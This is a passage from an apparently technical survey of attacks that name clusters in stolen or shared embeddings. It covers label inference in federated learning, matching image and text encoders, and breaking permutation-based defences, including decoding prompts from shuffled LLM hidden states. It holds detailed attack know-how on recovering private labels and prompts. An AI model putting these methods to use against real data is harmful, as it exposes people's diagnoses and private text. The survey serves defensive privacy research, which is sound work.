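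The comparison with earlier attacks is also weak. Jiang and colleagues report that their attack was 50% to 90% more accurate than model completion. But they ran model completion without the labelled examples it depends on, so it could do no better than random guessing.

### Hidden top layers can hide the names

When the label holder has its own top layers, the attack assumes that their weights all start out positive, and the attacker gives its invented top layers positive weights too. With two classes and a single output, the attacker then knows which way the output moves when its own model's output rises, and so which class is which.

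Starting weights are usually a mix of positive and negative. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, draws the starting weights of a standard layer evenly from a range centred on zero, so on average half of them are negative. If the top model has one weight for the attacker's output and that weight is negative, the gradient is reversed and the attack swaps the two clusters' names. With a random sign, the attack names the clusters correctly half the time, which is no better than guessing.

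With more than two classes, positive weights don't solve the problem either. If the label holder swaps the labels "3" and "8" and also swaps the starting weights of those two outputs, the gradients that reach the attacker don't change. The swapped weights are still positive and just as likely as the originals. So the attacker can't tell from the gradients which group is the threes without knowing something about the individual weights. The paper doesn't explain how the attack still reaches 82.8% accuracy on ten digits. One possible explanation is that the real and invented top layers started from the same values in the experiments.

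An earlier attack, *ExPLoit* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2021), had the same limit. It also needed no labelled examples, although the attacker knew the class frequencies. The attack treats the labels and the hidden top layers as unknowns, and adjusts them until they produce the gradients the attacker received. It grouped 99.96% of the training pictures correctly on CIFAR-10 and 94.4% on CIFAR-100. Kariyappa and Qureshi report clustering accuracy because, as they note, the true class of each group remains unknown.

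Arazzi, Krcek and colleagues (2023), in *Label Inference Attacks against Node-level Vertical Federated GNNs*, used a similar method on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Their attacker doesn't need to know the number of classes, because it can estimate that by clustering its embeddings. In this setting the attack scored between 86% and 99% on four smaller datasets, but 28% on a large one from Reddit. The researchers chose the attack's learning rate based on its accuracy, which a real attacker couldn't measure. The swapping argument applies here too whenever the attacker's copy of the top layers starts from its own random weights.

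The added-scores form of VFL has no hidden layers, so an attacker that knows which output stands for which class can learn the names. A label holder can withhold that knowledge by scrambling the class names before training, a defence described later.

### Noise and compression

Jiang and colleagues tested the attack against two common ways of protecting gradients. In the first, the label holder adds random noise to the gradients. The attack stayed accurate even when the noise was strong enough to noticeably damage the joint model. In the second, the label holder sends only the largest values in each gradient. This made little difference to the attack's accuracy on the breast cancer and credit data, but lowered it somewhat on MNIST.

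The attack works despite noise because it only has to rank the assignments. In the less clear of the two neural-network cases with the breast cancer data, the cosine was 0.871 for the right names and −0.695 for the wrong ones. Noise ten times as long as the gradient would shrink these to about 0.09 and −0.07. But if the network had 10,000 weights, only a small component of the noise would lie along the one direction that separates the two candidates. The gap between them would still be at least seven times the typical error, so the right names would almost always score higher.

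The margin is smaller with many classes, because two assignments that differ in only two names produce similar gradients. Noise also works better against attacks that use the gradients for more than a ranking. On MNIST, Kariyappa and Qureshi found that noise cut their attack's accuracy by 77% while lowering the joint model's accuracy by 4%. On CIFAR-10, noise that cut the attack's accuracy by a similar amount lowered the joint model's accuracy by 38%.

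### Features can predict a label without clustering by it

The attack depends on the attacker's features forming one cluster per class. Jiang and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable, because a party whose features didn't help predict the label would have no reason to take part. But features can help predict the label without clustering by class, as with the fake profiles in the DVD recommender.

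In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu and colleagues tested the 2022 clustering attack, which groups the embeddings of a jointly trained encoder, on labels that don't match the natural groups in the data. They kept the same images but merged the classes into broader ones, for example by sorting handwritten digits into odd and even. The attack's reported accuracy on MNIST fell from 85.5% for ten digits to 17.0% for odd and even, and they conclude that its success is largely an illusion.

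That fall comes mostly from how Liu and colleagues scaled the scores. To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, they divided each accuracy by that of random guessing and multiplied by 10%, the accuracy of guessing among ten classes. On this scale, a perfect attack on odd and even digits scores only 20%. A score of 17.0% means that the attack labelled 85% of the pictures correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Joint training had apparently led the encoder to separate odd digits from even ones, which helped the attack.

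On CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), the attack on the broadest classes did little or no better than chance. It was also weak on the original classes, scoring between 13.8% and 20.5%.

Training does not help the Label Enumeration Attack in this way, because the attack clusters the attacker's features before training begins. Two clusters of raw pictures would more likely reflect something like stroke thickness or slant than whether the digits are odd or even. If so, neither assignment would be much better than the other, even if the gradient clearly favoured one.

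### What a thief with stored vectors can use

A thief who has only a table of embeddings cannot name the clusters this way, because they have no gradient to compare. Even with the first gradient, the thief would need the network's input features and initial weights to simulate the gradient that each possible assignment of labels to clusters would produce. The stolen embeddings cannot replace these, because they come from the trained encoder and the first gradient depends on what the network computed before training.

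Training a model on the cluster labels still works without labelled examples, since it needs only the vectors and the clusters. The small classifier described earlier improved the CIFAR-10 clusters by retraining on its own predictions, and it works the same way whether the labels are class names or "cluster 1" to "cluster 10". It therefore gives the thief better groups without naming any of them.

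## Naming clusters from the distances between them

An attacker can measure the distances between clusters in a stolen table of embeddings, even though the table contains no gradients. In most image encoders, cats lie nearer to dogs than to trucks, and in most text encoders the word "cat" lies nearer to "dog" than to "truck". If the two patterns agree closely enough, an attacker who has only the vectors and a list of class names can name the clusters. The attacker embeds the names with a public text encoder, then looks for the assignment of names to clusters that makes the two sets of distances match.

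This approach, unlike the CLIP approach described earlier, is for image and text encoders that were trained separately, so their coordinates are unrelated. It uses only the distances within each space, which stay the same if all the vectors are rotated together.

### The quadratic assignment problem

Let A(i, j) be the distance between the centres of clusters i and j, and let B(c, d) be the distance between the embedded names c and d, with both tables scaled to the same units. The attacker wants the assignment π with the smallest

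disagreement = Σ (A(i, j) − B(π(i), π(j)))²

summed over all pairs of clusters. This is a quadratic assignment problem (QAP). The squares of the A's and of the B's add up to the same totals for every assignment, so the attacker can equally well look for the largest sum of products A × B.

The value of calling one cluster "cat" depends on which cluster is called "dog", so the pairings of clusters and names can't be scored separately, as the Hungarian algorithm requires. This makes the task a quadratic assignment problem (QAP), which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

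With two classes, there is only one distance between clusters, and swapping the names doesn't change it. An attacker therefore can't work out from distances alone which cluster is benign and which is malignant, however good the encoders are.

### Car, truck, cat and dog

Suppose the clusters are perfect and the distances are the same in both spaces. Cars and trucks are 6 apart, cats and dogs are 4 apart, and every vehicle is 10 from every animal. The 24 possible assignments fall into three groups:

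| Names | Assignments | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle names on vehicles, animal names on animals | 4 | 0 |
| Animal names on vehicles, vehicle names on animals | 4 | 8 |
| One vehicle name and one animal name on each pair | 16 | 104 |

Four assignments tie for the best fit to the distances, because swapping "car" with "truck" or "cat" with "dog" doesn't change the fit. If the classes are equally common, an attacker who picks one of the four at random labels half of the items correctly on average. One item known to be a car would identify both vehicle clusters but would not show which of the other two is cats and which is dogs.

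Now suppose that dogs and cars are only 8 apart in both spaces, perhaps because people often photograph and write about dogs in cars. This one change breaks the tie, because the right assignment still has a disagreement of 0 while the three that tied with it rise to 8.

One of the other assignments with a disagreement of 8 mislabels every item. It swaps "car" with "dog" and "truck" with "cat". Small errors in the distances can make it rank first.

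### Loose clusters move the centres

If a fraction e of each of two equal-sized clusters belongs to the other class, the centres move towards each other, and the distance between them shrinks to (1 − 2e) times its true value. For example, if k-means puts 20% of the cars with the trucks and 20% of the trucks with the cars, the distance between those two centres falls from 6 to 3.6. This is closer to the text encoder's distance between cats and dogs than to its distance between cars and trucks.

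After small changes in the other distances, the right names have a disagreement of 6.4 and the completely wrong ones have 4.8. An attacker who picks the names with the lowest disagreement therefore gets a label accuracy of 0%, even though the clustering accuracy is 90%.

Rare classes have a similar problem even when no item is in the wrong cluster. If a class's items form a round cloud in 512 dimensions, the average of 20 of them typically lies about five standard deviations from the true class average, so a small cluster looks farther from everything else than it is.

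The method can also fail when clusters are very tight. Under neural collapse, the class averages are all equally far apart, so all K! ways of assigning labels to clusters fit equally well. The method therefore works better on vectors from general-purpose encoders than on those from a thoroughly trained classifier.

### How solvers search

For ten classes, a computer can check every assignment of names to clusters, but *Discovering Algorithms with Computational Language Processing* (2025) notes that a quadratic assignment problem (QAP) of size 20 can already be challenging.

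The simplest shortcut, 2-opt, starts from a random assignment, swaps two names whenever that improves the match, and stops when no swap helps. Because it often stops at a poor assignment, people run it from many random starts. *Unpaired Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026) uses 50 starts to match 20 cluster centres. Another method, FAQ, allows fractional assignments during the search and improves them by solving a series of ordinary assignment problems.

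Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, adapted a slower method, the Hahn-Grant solver. For each possible pairing of a cluster with a name, it solves an ordinary assignment problem for the remaining clusters and names. Combining the results gives a lower bound on the disagreement of any assignment. If the solver finds an assignment that reaches this bound, no other assignment can be better.

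It found provably best assignments for up to 40 classes of CIFAR-100 images. The computation grows with the fifth power of the number of classes, and at 100 classes a large gap remained between the limit and the best assignment found.

How many classes are named correctly depends heavily on the solver. In one ten-class test, the solver of Schnaus and colleagues always found the best match, which named every class correctly. FAQ, another solver, never found that match and named 38% of the classes correctly.

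### Blind matching of pictures and words

Schnaus and colleagues tested 32 image encoders and 27 text encoders on four sets of pictures. CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 have ten classes each, while CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 have a hundred. In the main experiments, they averaged the image embeddings within each true class and the embeddings of several phrases for each class name. The solver received both sets of averages but not the pairing between them, so these experiments tested only the naming step.

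Most encoder pairs named more of the ten classes correctly than the 10% expected from guessing. How an encoder was trained mattered more than its size. DINOv2, which learns from pictures without captions or labels, did best on average.

Schnaus and colleagues then built a classifier without labels. They ran k-means on the CIFAR-10 embeddings, matched the cluster centres to the names, and gave every picture the name of its cluster. The table compares the results with those of the naming test on true groups, for two text encoders. Each figure is an average over 20 runs, and each run used a random half of the pictures.

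| Image encoder | Text encoder | Disagreement of best match | True groups: classes named correctly | K-means: pictures labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | MPNet | 0.33 | 20.5% | 28.8% |
| CLIP | RoBERTa | 0.40 | 47.0% | 28.6% |
| DeiT | MPNet | 0.27 | 28.5% | 26.8% |
| DeiT | RoBERTa | 0.27 | 59.0% | 45.4% |
| DINOv2 | MPNet | 0.46 | 69.5% | 37.3% |
| DINOv2 | RoBERTa | 0.32 | 100.0% | 51.1% |

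The classifier was more accurate than guessing with every pair of models, and its best accuracy was 51.1%. With DeiT and RoBERTa, the correct names would have given 84.6%, but the solver named only about half of the clusters correctly and reached 45.4%. Misplaced pictures lower accuracy both by getting the wrong label and by shifting the cluster centres that the solver uses to choose the names.

An attacker couldn't tell which row of the table applies, because the only one of these figures they can compute is the disagreement, which is a poor guide to accuracy. DeiT with MPNet had one of the two lowest disagreements but named only 28.5% of the classes correctly, while DINOv2 with MPNet had the highest and named 69.5% correctly.

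A better solver would not help in such cases, because these matchings already had the best possible scores. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) found the same problem on a smaller scale when matching 500 captions to 500 pictures, with 320 other pairs known. In each of its three tests, the matching with the best score had six or seven fewer correct pairs than another matching from the same set of runs.

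Results also varied between runs. With DINOv2 and MPNet, the share of classes named correctly had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points across runs that differed only in which half of the pictures they used.

For the larger datasets, Schnaus and colleagues chose subsets of classes whose image and text distances agreed well. Many subsets with fewer than about 40 classes could be matched accurately, but accuracy fell for larger ones. An attacker couldn't choose subsets this way, because it requires knowing the correct name of each class, and would have to match whatever classes are in the table.

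### Comparing ranks instead of distances

Two encoders may both place cats closer to dogs than to trucks but differ in how much closer. In *RankAlign*, Zhao, Fiorucci and Ballan (2026) therefore replace each similarity with its rank among all the similarities in the same space, and also use the order of each class's neighbours. They prove that, for three or more classes, the correct names are the only best match if all the similarities are different and both spaces rank them in the same order.

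They compared their method with the 2025 one on CIFAR-100, using CLIP for the pictures, a separate text encoder for the names, and the 2025 solver for both:

| Classes | Named correctly, raw similarities | Named correctly, ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 77% | 98% |
| 70 | 42% | 91% |
| 100 | 15% | 79% |

Even FAQ, which takes about three seconds for 100 classes, named 66% of them correctly when it used ranks, compared with 4% without them. Having many classes is therefore much less of an obstacle than the 2025 results suggested.

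These tests again used the true groups. Zhao and colleagues report that ranks also help when some of the group labels are wrong, which is closer to an attacker's situation. But ranks would not help with the loose clusters in the car and truck example, because mixing the two classes made car–truck the shortest distance in the stolen space, while cat–dog is the shortest in the text space.

### Translating vectors from an unknown text encoder

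If the stolen vectors represent text, an attacker can try to translate them all into the space of a public text encoder. The attacker can then run the class names through the same encoder and compare each translated vector directly with the vector for each name.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for this, called vec2vec, in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Their attacker has vectors from an unknown encoder that it can't query, and knows only that the hidden documents are text in a certain language. The attacker can run another encoder on its own text, but has no document for which it knows both encoders' vectors.

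The method trains networks to translate in both directions through a shared space, with three main aims:

- Translated vectors should be hard to distinguish from real vectors in the target space. Separate networks learn to spot the difference, and the translator learns to defeat them.
- A vector that goes to the other space and back should return to where it started.
- Similarities between vectors should survive the translation.

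Jha and colleagues trained each translator on short passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. Each of the two encoders received a different million passages. The researchers then translated new vectors and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates came from the same text. For pairs of encoders built on different base models, it did for 82% to 100% of the vectors, compared with almost none without translation.

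To read labels from the translated vectors, they embedded a list of possible labels and picked those nearest to each vector. On tweets with 19 topics, the nearest topic was correct for 24% to 38% of tweets. Embedding the tweets directly with a known encoder gave 24% to 34%, so translation lost little accuracy, and the errors came mainly from comparing tweets with topic names.

Hospital records were harder to match with diseases. The list had 2,673 disease descriptions, and Jha and colleagues counted a success if at least one of the ten descriptions nearest to a record's embedding applied to the patient. For encoders with different base models, the success rate with translation was 9% to 36%, compared with 3% to 20% without it and 76% to 100% with direct access to the right encoder.

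These tests label each record separately. An attacker could instead average the translated vectors in each cluster and use the Hungarian algorithm to match the averages to the names. Averaging would cancel some of the errors in individual translations, but not an error that shifts a whole cluster. Jha and colleagues didn't test this method.

For some encoder pairs, a language model judged that attempts to reconstruct the text itself revealed something about up to 80% of 50 company emails. Even reconstructions full of mistakes could be enough to name a cluster.

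### How many vectors the thief needs

Jha and colleagues varied the number of vectors from the unknown encoder for one pair of encoders, while keeping a million vectors from the known one:

| Vectors from the unknown encoder | Closest candidate is right |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 81% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 500,000 | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 92% |

A table with a few thousand records would thus be too small for vec2vec.

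The content of the table also matters. The translators tested on tweets and hospital records were trained on Natural Questions text embedded in both spaces. To repeat that attack, someone who stole a hospital's vectors would also need tens of thousands of vectors of general text from the same unknown encoder. Training on the hospital's vectors and unrelated public text would be harder, because the two collections would differ in content as well as in encoder.

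### Later methods are cheaper and more stable for text

Training vec2vec took one to seven days on a GPU for most pairs of encoders, and it often failed. In a test of 15 random starts with a fixed amount of training, 14 reached 80% accuracy for two related encoders, but only three did for unrelated ones. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several starts. A thief would find it harder to pick the best start, because they have no matching pairs to measure accuracy with.

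*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced the competing networks with k-means clustering and a quadratic assignment problem (QAP). K-means groups each collection into broad themes, and solving the QAP matches the theme centres across collections by comparing the similarities among centres within each one. The method uses the matched centres as landmarks to pair up individual vectors, then fits a rotation to those pairs and refines it. It works with 60,000 vectors on an ordinary processor.

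Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, built on this with GeoWarP, which uses a stronger QAP solver. They compared the three methods on ten pairs of text encoders by measuring the share of wrong texts that ranked ahead of the right one. The average was 41% for vec2vec, not far from the 50% of random ranking, 0.03% for mini-vec2vec and 0.00% for GeoWarP. These tests also used Natural Questions, so they don't show how well the methods work on narrow private data. Still, instability is no longer much protection for a large table of text vectors.

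### Pictures to text is still unreliable

GeoWarP can also connect an image encoder to a text encoder. Schnaus and colleagues fitted it on separate sets of photographs and captions from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. On average across 21 pairs of encoders, 15.4% of the captions ranked ahead of the right one. When the captions came from a different collection, the figure rose to 23.6%, so the method doesn't depend on a hidden one-to-one match between the two sets.

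With the DINOv2 and MPNet encoders, GeoWarP labelled 69.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 37.3% for the 2025 classifier. But GeoWarP had learned from tens of thousands of varied COCO photographs in the same image space, while the 2025 classifier used only the CIFAR-10 vectors. A thief whose table covers only ten classes is closer to the second case.

Yin, Mao and colleagues reran GeoWarP on COCO in *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) and got nearly the same average, 14.6%. They counted a run as a failure if more than 5% of the captions ranked ahead of the right one. GeoWarP failed in 68 of 105 runs, and vec2vec in all 105.

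Their own method had no failures. It combines the vectors that several image encoders produce for the same pictures, does the same for text, and aligns the two combined spaces. It raised the average share of pictures labelled correctly across ten datasets from 10.9% to 19.6%. A thief usually has only one vector per item and can't add others without the original pictures, so the method is of little use with an ordinary table of stolen embeddings.

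Yin and colleagues also detected failures without known pairs by checking whether other pairs of encoders were consistent with the same matches. This check separated good results from bad ones better than the match score did. A thief could try a weaker version by matching one stolen table against several public text encoders. Agreement between the matches would be some evidence that they are correct, but any errors in the stolen distances would affect them all.

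### Do encoders really share a geometry?

All of these attacks rely on some form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models grow and train on more varied data, their embeddings converge on the same pattern of similarities, even if one model learns from pictures and another from text.

The evidence is stronger within one kind of data than between two kinds, such as text and pictures. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that more capable language models still agree better with vision models if the captions are clean and informative, but that this agreement is well below the agreement between two models of the same kind. This fits the finding that translation is near-perfect between text encoders but often fails between pictures and text.

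Larger models may not close the gap. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that part of the mismatch arises because pictures and text contain different information, so they expect it to persist in larger models. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained models can learn the same representation up to a rotation, but only if their training examples relate the same states of the world in the same way. Next-word prediction doesn't meet this condition well. A text encoder with 109 million parameters, trained to meet it more closely, agreed with vision models better than language models 660 times its size did.

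Some of the agreement also comes from superficial features of the images. Schnaus and colleagues found in 2025 that even raw pixels and untrained networks agree with text slightly better when the pictures are matched to the right captions. They suggest that simple cues, such as the green background in pictures of farm animals, explain this. An attacker can exploit these cues too, but background cues are no help when every class has the same background, as in chest scans.

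### Narrow and specialised classes

The hypothesis is weakest where the data are most specialised. When Yin and colleagues tried to match radiology images with their captions, and molecules with their descriptions, both GeoWarP and their own method stayed close to random ranking. A simple rotation did much better when they supplied the true pairs, so the vectors contained usable information about which items belonged together. But wrong matches scored higher than the right ones, as in the car and truck example, so a more thorough search would not have helped.

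Classes that differ only in fine detail are also hard to name. Labels for aircraft models and traffic signs remained poor even when Yin and colleagues used true pairs from COCO to fit the rotation. A general text encoder may place two aircraft names close together because the words appear in similar articles, while an image encoder separates the aircraft by shape.

Results were worse on two sets of detailed captions with far fewer pictures than COCO. With GeoWarP, about 35% of the captions ranked ahead of the right one. Those sets also differ from COCO in style, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss comes from having fewer vectors.

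## Defences that hide the class names

An owner who can't stop embeddings from clustering can still try to hide which class each cluster represents. This has little downside, because a network learns equally well whatever its owner calls the classes. The attacker can still group the embeddings well but has less evidence for naming the groups.

### Secret class keys

*Key Protected Classification for Collaborative Learning* (Sariyildiz, Cinbis and Ayday, 2019) presents a scheme of this kind for parties who train a shared network without showing each other their data. The scheme guards against a dishonest participant who trains an image generator alongside the shared classifier. The participant adjusts the generator to raise the classifier's score for one of the victim's classes, such as a particular person's face, until the generated images resemble the victim's private photographs.

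The scheme withholds those scores. Each party draws a random vector, called a class key, for each of its classes and keeps it private during training. The shared network outputs a vector φ(x) of length 1, and the score for class c is

φ(x) · ψ_c

where ψ_c is the key for that class. Training turns each item's output towards the key of its class. The keys do the job of the head's weight vectors, but they stay fixed and only their owner knows them. This hardly affects accuracy. When one party held all the data, fixed keys gave 94.8% on CIFAR-10 and 73.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.0% and 74.2% for ordinary training.

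The participant could still guess a key, so keys need to be long, like passwords. In many dimensions, two random unit vectors are nearly at right angles and about 1.41 apart. Their cosine similarity is typically about 0.09 for keys of 128 numbers and 0.008 for keys of 16,384.

Sariyildiz and colleagues ran the generator attack with the victim's exact key, and it reproduced handwritten digits and faces. When they used keys at chosen distances from the real one, the digits were unrecognisable at distances of 0.5 or more and the faces at 1.1 or more. The attack failed on both when they used random keys of 16,384 numbers.

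Shorter random keys were less safe. When the keys had 128 numbers, the generator still learned faces that probably belonged to a real class, even though a random key of that length has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being within a distance of 1.1 from any given real key. Distance from the real keys therefore doesn't fully measure safety.

None of these experiments tried clustering the network's outputs.

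### Clusters reveal the keys but not the names

Training gathers the outputs for each class around that class's key, so someone who steals a table of outputs can estimate each key by averaging a cluster. This contradicts the argument by Sariyildiz and colleagues that an attacker has no signal for guessing keys better than at random.

Suppose each output has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with its key and otherwise scatters in random directions. A single output is then at a distance of 0.77 from its key. The average of 100 outputs with the same key, rescaled to length 1, is only about 0.10 away, well within the distance at which the generator attack worked on digits.

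A participant can also find class names by running the shared network on its own items. For example, anyone can write a 3 and feed it to the network. The output will be near the key for threes, which shows which class that key belongs to. This is harder if the class is a private person's face.

A thief who has only the outputs can't name a cluster by finding its key, because the owner drew the key at random. The scheme also removes most of the evidence in the distances between clusters, because long random keys are all about equally far apart. Some of the usual pattern may survive in new items, since the embedding of a cat that the network half mistakes for a dog will lie partway towards the dog key.

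However, pulling each class towards one point makes the clusters tighter, so an attacker who uses a labelled example to label its cluster is more likely to be correct. Using several keys for a class doesn't prevent this. If two parties hold the same class and draw different keys for it, the outputs settle between the two keys, with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to each, and the class still forms one cluster.

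The keys usually stay secret only during training. The parties then publish them so that everyone can use the classifier, and a thief can compare each stolen vector with the keys instead of clustering. The parties can keep the keys private only if they want a shared encoder but not a shared classifier.

### The label mapping table

In *LEA*, Jiang and colleagues propose a simpler defence against their own attack, which names clusters by comparing simulated gradients with a real one. Before training, the label holder makes a secret table that replaces each class name with another. It trains on the replacement names and translates the model's predictions back. An attacker can still work out which replacement name belongs to each cluster, but not which real class that name stands for.

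This puts the participant in much the same position as someone who has stolen only embeddings. It gives no extra protection against an actual thief, because a table of embeddings does not contain the class names.

Jiang and colleagues tested the defence against attackers who had labelled examples from different shares of the classes:

| Dataset (classes) | Result with the label mapping table |
|---|---|
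| Breast cancer (2) | Random guessing if the attacker has no examples; no protection once it has examples of one class |
| Credit (2) | No protection, even without examples |
| MNIST digits (10) | Attack accuracy rises with the number of classes the attacker has examples of |

Hiding the class names can fail as a defence in two situations. The first is when the attacker has labelled examples, because each example's label probably applies to its whole cluster. The second is when there are only two classes, because an attacker who can name one cluster can also name the other.

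The defence also fails when the classes differ greatly in size, because the attacker can match clusters to classes by size. Jiang and colleagues give the credit data as an example, but the attack did little or no better on that data than always guessing "no default", so the test doesn't show that the attacker could pick out the defaulters.

A participant can also name clusters by looking at its own data, whatever the label holder's table contains. In the MNIST experiments, the attacker held more than half of every picture, which is often enough to recognise the digit. In loan records, a cluster with many missed payments would be an obvious candidate for the defaulters.

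Jiang and colleagues describe the table as mapping each label to a different one. If that means no class may keep its own name, the only possible table for two classes is a swap. An attacker who didn't know about the swap would get most labels wrong, but one who did could reverse it. The label holder should instead toss a coin to decide whether to swap the names.

### AI-Guardian's permuted labels

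AI-Guardian, a 2023 defence, used a secret permutation of class names that was meant to protect an image classifier against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause wrong answers. Its designers trained one network to give the normal label for an ordinary picture and a permuted label for a picture with a secret pattern pasted over part of it. The defended system added the pattern to each input, ran the network and reversed the permutation.

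Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, trained 100 such ten-class models, each with a different random permutation, and recovered every permutation exactly. He scored each pair of classes by how easily small changes to pictures of one class made the network output the other. For each class, the secret training had made one target unusually easy to reach, and that target was the permuted label.

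These scores form a ten-by-ten table, so the Hungarian algorithm could have found the best overall match, but taking the easiest target for each class was enough.

The attack needed the undefended network, including its gradients, and images to test it on. AI-Guardian's design allowed attackers to have that network. The attack didn't have to query the defended system to recover the permutation, but it did to find the rest of the secret. A thief with only a table of embeddings couldn't do the same, because they would have no network to probe.

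Carlini criticises the designers for relying entirely on a secret without trying to extract it themselves. They also never defined the set of patterns users should choose from, so it is hard to judge how difficult the secret is to guess.

### Shuffled hidden states in language models

People who run a language model on someone else's hardware may want to hide their prompts from the host. Encrypted computation can do this but is thousands of times slower than running the model normally. Three schemes, PermLLM, STIP and Centaur, speed it up by showing a party some of the model's hidden states, the vectors its layers compute for each token. The numbers in these vectors are first shuffled into a secret order.

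Pal, Choi and colleagues, in *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, calculate that a vector of 1,000 numbers has about 10^2567 possible orders. Yet Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, decoded almost every prompt they tried.

Shuffling a hidden state changes the order of its numbers but not their values. An attacker who can run the model can therefore check whether a candidate token produces the same set of values, counting repeats, without working out the order. Each hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the attacker can recover the prompt one token at a time, and the work grows linearly with prompt length instead of exponentially.

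PermLLM shuffles both the numbers within each vector and the order of the vectors, which was the hardest case tested. The attack recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of prompts without error, depending on the model and the layer. The tests used 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens and two models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

The attacker needed the hidden states and, in these tests, the model's weights, which are public for both models. STIP and Centaur hide the original weights from the host, but Thomas and colleagues explain how the attack could work with the permuted weights that the host receives. Someone who has only a table of vectors from a private encoder can't use this kind of attack, because they have no way to generate candidates.

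STIP and Centaur also relied on a theorem about distance correlation, a measure of how strongly two sets of data depend on each other. The theorem shows that, on average, the shuffled outputs of a random linear map depend on the input no more strongly than a random projection of the input to a single number does. Thomas and colleagues reply that a single number may be enough to identify a token, because the attacker only has to pick from a finite list. They also prove that data can have a low distance correlation with the original and still allow accurate reconstruction. The same caution applies to class names, which come from a much shorter list.

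The 2025 attack by Thomas and colleagues had not broken a shuffle that mixes all the numbers in all the vectors together. Shuffling combined with a small amount of random noise reduced the overlap between the decoded and original text from 1.00 to 0.07 without measurably harming the model, while noise alone left the overlap at 0.93. The researchers warned that a better attack might still succeed. The conference version, *Hidden No More* (2025), reports that the attack remains effective against various defences based on permutation and noise.

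Later schemes have had similar problems. KV-Cloak protects the vectors that a language model stores while it generates text. It uses a new shuffle for the rows of each block but reuses its other secrets across requests. Its claimed security relied on there being b! possible orders for a block of b rows, but *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) shows that the effective number can be much smaller. If all the rows are identical, for instance, every order gives the same block. The paper's attack recovered much of the meaning of the hidden prompts, and KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the flaw.

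### When a secret permutation does protect

A permutation can also hide which token each number in a model's vocabulary stands for, much as a label mapping table hides class names. *AlienLM* (2026) reports that attackers recovered fewer than 0.22% of the tokens in its own tests. Matching tokens by frequency identified only a few common ones. Even an attacker with the adapted model's weights found many plausible matches for each token, because many tokens have similar embeddings.

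An attacker who had 1,000 texts in both forms knew roughly 20,000 tokens, less than 16% of the vocabulary, and couldn't work out any others from them. But the tokens that appear in 1,000 texts are mostly common ones, so the attacker could probably still read much of an ordinary message.

Comparing these cases shows how little the number of permutations matters:

| Secret | Possible permutations | Evidence the attacker had | Result |
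|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer labels | At most 2 | None about the real names | Random guessing |
| AI-Guardian's labels | 3.6 million | A score for each pair of classes | All 100 recovered |
| Order of 1,000 numbers in a hidden state | About 10^2567 | Whether a candidate token gives the same numbers | Nearly all prompts decoded |
| AlienLM's tokens | More than 10^456,000 | Frequencies, known texts or model weights | Under 0.22% of tokens recovered |

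The large number of ways to match K names to K clusters (K!) offers no protection when the attacker can score each pairing of a cluster with a name, because the Hungarian algorithm then finds the best matching quickly.

Secrecy works when the attacker's evidence fits every assignment equally well, so that the attacker can only name the clusters at random. This requires all of the following:

- The classes are about equally common, or the attacker doesn't know their frequencies.
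- The attacker has no labelled examples and can't make any by running the encoder.
- The attacker can't see the original items or reconstruct them well enough to recognise a class.
- The distances between clusters don't resemble any pattern the attacker can relate to the class names.

A label mapping table changes none of these conditions, since it only removes the class names from the training signals. Secret keys help with the condition on distances but not with the other three. An owner can't easily verify that the conditions hold, because they depend on what the attacker knows. The conditions can also stop holding after the theft, for example when a hospital publishes how common each diagnosis is among its patients.

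According to *DeepInvert* (2026), designers usually pair a permuted vocabulary with another way of disguising the data. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026), for example, combines a secret permutation with noise and other changes to the model's weights, because a permutation alone leaves some statistical properties unchanged and an attacker can match those.

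### Which items share a class

An attacker can learn something useful from permuted data without recovering the permutation. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies a system that returns a model's intermediate results in shuffled order so that users can't copy the model. Kim and Lee recovered a summary of each layer that doesn't depend on the order. This summary was enough to identify a model and the model it came from.

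For stolen embeddings, the corresponding leak is which items belong together. Renaming the classes doesn't change these groupings, so neither secret keys nor a label mapping table can hide them. In the earlier example with 300 pictures of cats, dogs and cars, two pictures chosen at random show the same kind of thing 33% of the time, while two from the same cluster do so 79% of the time. The attacker gets this information without naming any cluster.

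Clustering can do harm even without the class names if the table shows whom each vector belongs to. A patient who knows their diagnosis and finds their own record can see who else probably has the same one. If a few people in a cluster make expensive claims, an insurer could treat everyone in that cluster alike without learning the name of the disease. If the table holds several scans of each patient, a move from one cluster to another suggests that the patient's condition has changed.

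The thief can also keep the table until something reveals a cluster's class name. If one person in a cluster talks publicly about their illness, even years later, the thief learns the probable diagnosis of everyone else in it.

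## Defences that stop embeddings from clustering by class

Embeddings still cluster by class when the owner keeps the class names secret. To hide the clusters, the owner has to change the embeddings themselves, and most changes that keep them useful also keep them clustered.

### One secret rotation for the whole table

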